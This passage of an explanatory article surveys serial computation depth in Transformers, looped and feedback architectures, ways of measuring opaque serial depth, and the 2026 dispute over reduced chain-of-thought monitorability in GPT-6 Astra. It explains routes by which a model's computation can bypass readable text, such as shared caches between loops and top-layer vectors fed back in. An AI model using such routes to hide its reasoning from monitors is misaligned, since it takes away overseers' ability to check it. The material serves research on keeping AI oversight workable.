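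Mixed models require both sets of methods, and some also have mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. Barez and colleagues point out that patching one layer in such a model can change which of these networks process a token in later layers. Nemotron 3.5 combines mixture-of-experts, attention and Mamba-2 layers. Wang and Reid could read its residual stream and recurrent states, but their lens left out the key-value cache and so covered only part of the model's memory.

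## Serial depth: how much a model computes between written tokens

A Transformer trains in parallel because no layer needs the output of the same or a higher layer at an earlier position. The same property limits how many steps the model can take in sequence. In a model with 26 layers, a calculation passes through at most 26 layers before the next token appears, whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand. An LSTM has no such limit, because its state after 10,000 tokens results from 10,000 updates, each depending on the one before.

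A Transformer can get past the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers, as current language models usually do. Each written token enters the model again at the bottom layer and passes through all the layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by around forty researchers, points out that information has no other way to get from later layers back to earlier ones. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, some of the work has to go through the text, where people can read it. Analysts have to recover the rest from activations.

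A model can pass only a little information forward through each token it writes. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a written token conveys at most log₂ |V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 16 bits, while the top layer's vector has thousands of numbers. The cache retains results from lower layers, but only layers above the one that produced a result can use it.

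### Eight swaps in three rounds

Suppose three balls lie in the order ABC and someone swaps two of them, eight times in all. Each swap can be written as three digits that say which old position each ball comes from, so 213 exchanges the first two balls. An LSTM could keep the current order in its state and update it at each swap:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
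| Swap | 213 | 132 | 321 | 213 | 132 | 213 | 321 | 213 |
| Order afterward | BAC | BCA | ACB | CAB | CBA | BCA | ACB | CAB |

The swaps can also be combined before anyone knows the order of the balls. To combine two moves, take the digits of the first in the order that the second gives. For 213 followed by 132, these are the first, third and second digits of 213, which makes 231. Three rounds of pairing are enough for all eight swaps:

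| Round | Combined moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231, 231, 312, 231 |
| 2 | 312, 123 |
| 3 | 312 |

The last move turns ABC into CAB, as before. The parallel scan for linear recurrences uses the same idea. If each layer of a Transformer does one round, three layers can replace eight serial steps.

Trained models do something similar. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to compose permutations (rearrangements like these) and found two mechanisms. One closely resembles the rounds of pairing. The other first computes whether the combined rearrangement is even or odd, which rules out some answers, and then uses pairing to choose among the rest. In the example, an even number of swaps can only produce ABC, BCA or CAB. Models that learned the first mechanism tended to generalize better.

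An LSTM that tracks the balls has the order CBA somewhere in its state after the fifth swap. A Transformer that pairs moves may instead compute a combined move as an intermediate result, such as 123 for the last four swaps, which isn't an order the balls were in at that point. A probe for only the current order could therefore miss most of the calculation.

With a fixed number of layers, a Transformer cannot perform enough rounds of pairing for a long enough sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a Transformer with limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain type of logical circuit can, one whose depth stays constant as the text gets longer. Computer scientists widely believe that no such circuit can compose arbitrarily long series of permutations of five or more objects. Merrill and Sabharwal also speculated that there is a general parallelism tradeoff, in which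 any architecture as easy to parallelize as the Transformer has similar limits. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) then proved the same limit for Mamba and similar linear recurrences. These models carry a state from token to token, but the simple updates that make them easy to train in parallel also restrict what the state can track.

Permutations are a weak example of the limit for texts of realistic length, because ten rounds of pairing cover 1,024 swaps and 20 rounds cover about a million. A model with a few dozen layers has plenty of depth for that in principle. Pairing works because a combined move takes no longer to describe than a single one. Many other calculations don't combine this way, such as the repeated squaring that the scan can't parallelize. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in reasonable time have no shallow solution,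 including a standard form of planning under uncertainty. For these problems, a model needs either more depth or a chain of thought. In the ball example, a model that writes the order after each swap has to combine only one move per token, and the reader can follow every step.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

Counting layers is a crude way to measure how much a model can do between written tokens, because a layer can contain anything from a single multiplication to a whole attention step. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count elementary operations instead. They work at Google DeepMind. Their measure comes from computer science, where a circuit is a calculation broken down into simple operations called gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. (This is a different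 sense of "circuit" from the one in interpretability research.)

Each gate can add or multiply two numbers, or apply a function to one number. Adding n numbers in pairs therefore takes a depth of log₂ n, rounded up. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a total depth of 9. The first hidden layer takes one multiplication and one nonlinear function, a depth of 2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by their weights in parallel, adds the results in two rounds and applies the function, a depth of 4. The output takes one round of multiplication and two rounds of addition, a depth of 3.

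For a language model, the analyst also marks which points in the calculation count as interpretable, such as the input and each written token. Opaque serial depth is the longest path that doesn't pass through any of these points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a table listing the output for every possible input, which would be shallow but far too large to build.

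Brown-Cohen and colleagues work out how this depth grows with the number of layers L, the number of tokens T and the size of the vectors D. Their formulas leave out constant factors, and the last column applies them to an invented example with L = 32, D = 4,096 and T = 8,192, so only the comparison between rows matters.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) | 800 |
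| Recurrent blocks instead of attention | O((L + T) log D) | 98,688 |
| Transformer with 1,000 unreadable reasoning steps | O(L × 1,000 × (log T + log D)) | 800,000 |

In a Transformer, the longest path goes up through every layer once. The log T term comes from adding up the softmax weights over all the tokens. In a recurrent network, the path can also go from token to token, and each of these steps makes it longer. If the text doubles in length, the Transformer's longest path grows only to 832, while the recurrent network's almost doubles to 196,992.

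The formula for recurrent blocks applies only to networks that must compute their states in order. A linear recurrence has a shallower circuit, the scan, even if a program runs the model one token at a time. It is less clear whether the formula applies to nonlinear networks with stable dynamics, because Newton's method can closely approximate their states in a few scans. A network that trains easily in parallel therefore tends to have low serial depth, even if it is recurrent.

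For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated actual numbers:

| Model | Added each time the text doubles | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 8 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of the extra parameters widen the model instead of lengthening its longest path.

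Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a program that does the calculation automatically in seconds and gives results about 28 percent higher. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones. The comparison is loose because their mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers. The design may reduce depth mainly because it lets developers add parameters without adding layers.

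### Upper bounds and readable points

All these figures are upper bounds. Finding the shallowest circuit for a network is practically impossible, but the true depth is at most that of any known circuit that computes the same function, so finding a shallower one would lower the bound. The figures also measure how much serial computation the architecture allows, which can be far more than a trained model performs.

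The choice of gates alone makes a large difference. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a single gate. They work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, which published an earlier version in September 2026. By their count, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954, less than half the earlier figure. Its 22 layers with a short attention window contribute 73 each, its four layers with attention over the whole text contribute 79 each, and producing the output token takes 32. For standard Transformers in general, they give the approximation

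depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where d is the size of the vectors, S is the length of the text and both logarithms are rounded up. Because the result depends so much on convention, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's.

Deciding which points count as readable is harder. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that there is no clean definition and suggest two ways to decide. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. The other is to look at how the model was trained. The content is probably understandable if training taught the model to imitate human text at that point and later training put little other pressure on the content.

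Sheffield and colleagues use a version of the training criterion. Their measure, NLS depth, counts a point as readable if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and its possible outputs are still the tokens of that material. Developers must also not have changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. The depth can therefore be calculated before training begins, but a chain of thought still counts as readable if reinforcement learning turns it into gibberish. A stricter rule could require the text to stay legible, but Sheffield and colleagues worry that developers would then train models to produce clean-looking text that no longer reflects the models' reasoning.

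The effect of various designs on NLS depth shows how the rule works:

| Design | Effect on NLS depth |
|---|---|
| Training a model to do several written steps in one pass | none |
| Mamba and DeltaNet layers | moderate increase |
| Running all the layers k times per token | k times as much |
| Reasoning in 1,000 vectors instead of words | 1,000 times as much |

For models that generate text by diffusion, the measured depth depends heavily on this choice. These models write many tokens at once and revise them over several steps. If only tokens pass from step to step, both groups count them as readable, so the depth is that of a single step. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between steps, which gives it a high NLS depth. But Sheffield and colleagues cite DeepMind researchers who say they can often work out what these vectors encode. Anyone who accepts that could count the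 vectors as readable, and the measured depth would fall sharply. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that decoding vectors can replace readable text, especially in larger models.

The measure can also give too much weight to trivial work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because each of its 61 layers twice normalizes sets of 16 numbers, repeating the process many times, which adds a total of 12,200 to the score. These steps have no learned parameters and can't contain hidden reasoning, so Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. They take Kimi-K3's score more seriously because the model uses a form of DeltaNet, which adds real serial computation, though they consider it less worrying than the same depth from ordinary layers.

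No open-weight model that reasons in text has a serial depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling it takes 16 times as many active parameters. If this trend and the growth of training compute continue, depth will double every three to four years. A new architecture could increase it much faster.

### Running the same layers several times

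A looped Transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it writes a token, so it reuses parameters from layer to layer, whereas an ordinary recurrent network reuses them from token to token. Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026 that passes each token through its 22 layers twice. The arithmetic and the key-value cache are about the same as for 44 different layers, but the model stores the parameters of only 22. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer passes per token.

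The idea of looping layers dates back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues developed it further in a model with 3.5 billion parameters. The model has two initial layers, a block of four layers that is looped, and two final layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that a user can choose it afterward. A token goes through 132 layer passes with 32 loops and 260 with 64. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, leveled off after about eight loops, while scores on math and programming continued to rise.

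*Beyond Parameters* (2025), which Raschka also describes, found that looping hardly changes how much a model can memorize but improves its performance on multi-step math problems. This fits the idea that extra loops mainly add serial computation.

Many of the usual tools still work on a looped model, since each position has a residual stream and attention still moves information between positions. Looping may also give analysts another way to look inside. The final layers of Geiping and colleagues' model have to turn the state into a prediction after different numbers of loops, so an analyst can apply them after every loop and see how the prediction changes. This gives only a series of possible next words, which is much less informative than a written argument. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used this method and the logit lens on the same model while the model did arithmetic, and found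 little evidence of readable intermediate steps. Its results also depended heavily on the layer and the method.

Looping complicates experiments on single components. An attention head in a looped layer runs once per loop and may do something different each time. Removing the head from the model removes it from every loop, so an analyst studying its role in the second loop has to remove it from that loop only.

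A fixed number of loops limits the serial depth between tokens only if each loop has its own cache entries. Geiping and colleagues also proposed sharing the cache between loops to save memory. Suppose a model runs four loops but has cache space for two, so that the third loop overwrites the entries of the first. At the next token, the first loop reads results from the third. Information has moved from a later loop to an earlier one without going through a written token, and this can happen at every token. The chain grows by about two loops per token, or 2,000 loops over 1,000 tokens, even though no token goes through more than four. Sheffield and colleagues therefore treat this variant as a very large increase in depth. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing the cache between loops, but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate caches.

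### Feeding the final vector back into the model

In a looped model, the written token is still the only input to the next pass. Other designs also feed the top layer's vector into that pass. In COCONUT, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2024, that vector replaces the token during reasoning, so there is no text to read until the model starts its answer.

The full-bandwidth Transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps the token and adds the vector. At each step, the next input is

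u_t = W_H h_{t-1} ⊙ σ(W_G e_t)

Here h_{t-1} is the top-layer vector from the previous step, and e_t is the vector of the token just written. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The token gates the old vector. The model still writes ordinary text, but unwritten results can now also return to the bottom layer.

This brings back the old training problem, because each position needs the final vector from the one before. Wang and colleagues approximate these vectors repeatedly, as in the parallel methods for nonlinear networks. They run the model on all positions at once, shift the resulting vectors one position to the right, and run it again with them as inputs. A model trained with one or two passes became unstable when the feedback went on for longer. Using three passes in 3 percent of the batches was enough to stabilize it.

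The models had a billion parameters. After instruction tuning, a model trained on 200 billion tokens solved 67.9 percent of a set of grade-school math problems with feedback and 64.5 percent without it. An ordinary Transformer trained on the same number of tokens solved 62.9 percent, and one trained on twice as many solved 68.4 percent. The extra passes meant that training took about 1.28 times as much compute. Before instruction tuning, feedback also often shortened the written reasoning, possibly because the vectors carried some of the intermediate results. This effect was weaker after tuning.

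Wang and colleagues say that feedback adds no asymptotic serial depth, while Sheffield and colleagues say it could increase NLS depth enormously. Both can be right, because they count different paths. Writing 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 sequential passes with or without feedback. In an ordinary Transformer, the path from one pass to the next goes through a readable token, and feedback adds a second path that bypasses the text.

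The actual depth may be much smaller than that path suggests. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed the cache for four math solutions with three parallel passes, the most probable next token matched the step-by-step calculation at 99.88 percent of positions. If three passes nearly reproduce the model's behavior, the model can't be relying much on chains of hundreds of steps. But the test and the model were both small, and later training could teach a model to use longer chains.

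In an ordinary Transformer, anyone with the model and the saved text can recompute every activation in one pass. With feedback, a single pass over the text gives different activations, so an analyst has to save the vectors, replay the text token by token or accept an approximation. Feedback also sends results from the top to the lower layers, so an analyst can no longer assume that lower layers contain only the early stages of processing. On artificial sequences, this let probes recover information about the beginning of the sequence more accurately from the lower layers.

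An LSTM's whole memory can be examined in one state at each token. A looped Transformer has more stages to examine at each token, but with separate caches, every long calculation must still pass through the written text. A full-bandwidth Transformer also writes text, but some of the information that returns to its bottom layer bypasses that text.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These distinctions became a public issue in September 2026. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve the model would make less of its thinking visible. According to Raschka, the article identified the technique as recurrent depth, or looped Transformers.

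The use of looping remains unconfirmed. Raschka considers it highly likely but stresses that the evidence is unverified reporting. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, treats it as fact and writes that OpenAI researchers said they had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible. Looped models can write a chain of thought like any other model and just do more computation before each token, so Kahn's claim that a looped model produces no natural language except its final answer is wrong in general.

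Critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Several told Kahn that other companies might copy the technique and extend it until a model's reasoning became completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, called for an industry standard with technical specifications. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

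Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chains of thought were getting harder to monitor for reasons that don't depend on architecture. If his figure is right, these models can't be running dozens of extra loops per token on top of a network as deep as GPT-4. They could be running a few loops of a shallower network, or have more layers and no loops.

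Pachocki didn't say whether by depth he meant the path to one token or the longest unreadable path through a whole text, and the two could differ greatly. In a looped model with a shared cache, the path to one token could be short while the longest unreadable path grew with every token. There is no public evidence that Astra shares its cache this way. GPT-4 is also an old point of comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

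OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's chain of thought can be monitored, according to safety documentation quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. The Stack reports that Astra's written reasoning is often shorter, and is more often empty or nearly empty. It adds that OpenAI is confident that changes in architecture did not cause the decrease, and that the decrease goes along with a better ability to do tasks without writing out the steps. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear and that greater depth could be an important factor. Outsiders can't test either view without details of the architecture.

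Raschka's simpler explanation is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs fewer written steps to correct them. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, uses about 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, yet nobody concludes that Sol is much harder to interpret. Shorter reasoning alone is therefore weak evidence of looping.

Astra's results also support the objection that depth is a poor proxy for what a model can do without writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes the model as much better at working without a chain of thought. If Pachocki is right about the depth, much of that improvement may have come from using the available layers better. Developers can train a model to do in a single pass what previously took several written steps, which removes those steps from the text without changing the model's depth. Depth limits how much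 serial work a model can do without writing, but models of the same depth can differ greatly in how much they do.

Researchers could instead measure directly how hard a task a model can do without writing any steps. Sheffield and colleagues recommend this as a complement, but it is possible only after training, and a low score may mean that the researchers failed to get the model to try.

Pachocki repeated OpenAI's concern about the trend in a later essay, *An Alien Mind*, writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI says it is still investigating what the findings on Astra mean for more capable models. Kahn reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture. To settle the question of depth, OpenAI would have to say how many times a token passes through each layer, whether the passes share a cache and whether any vector returns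 to the bottom layer.
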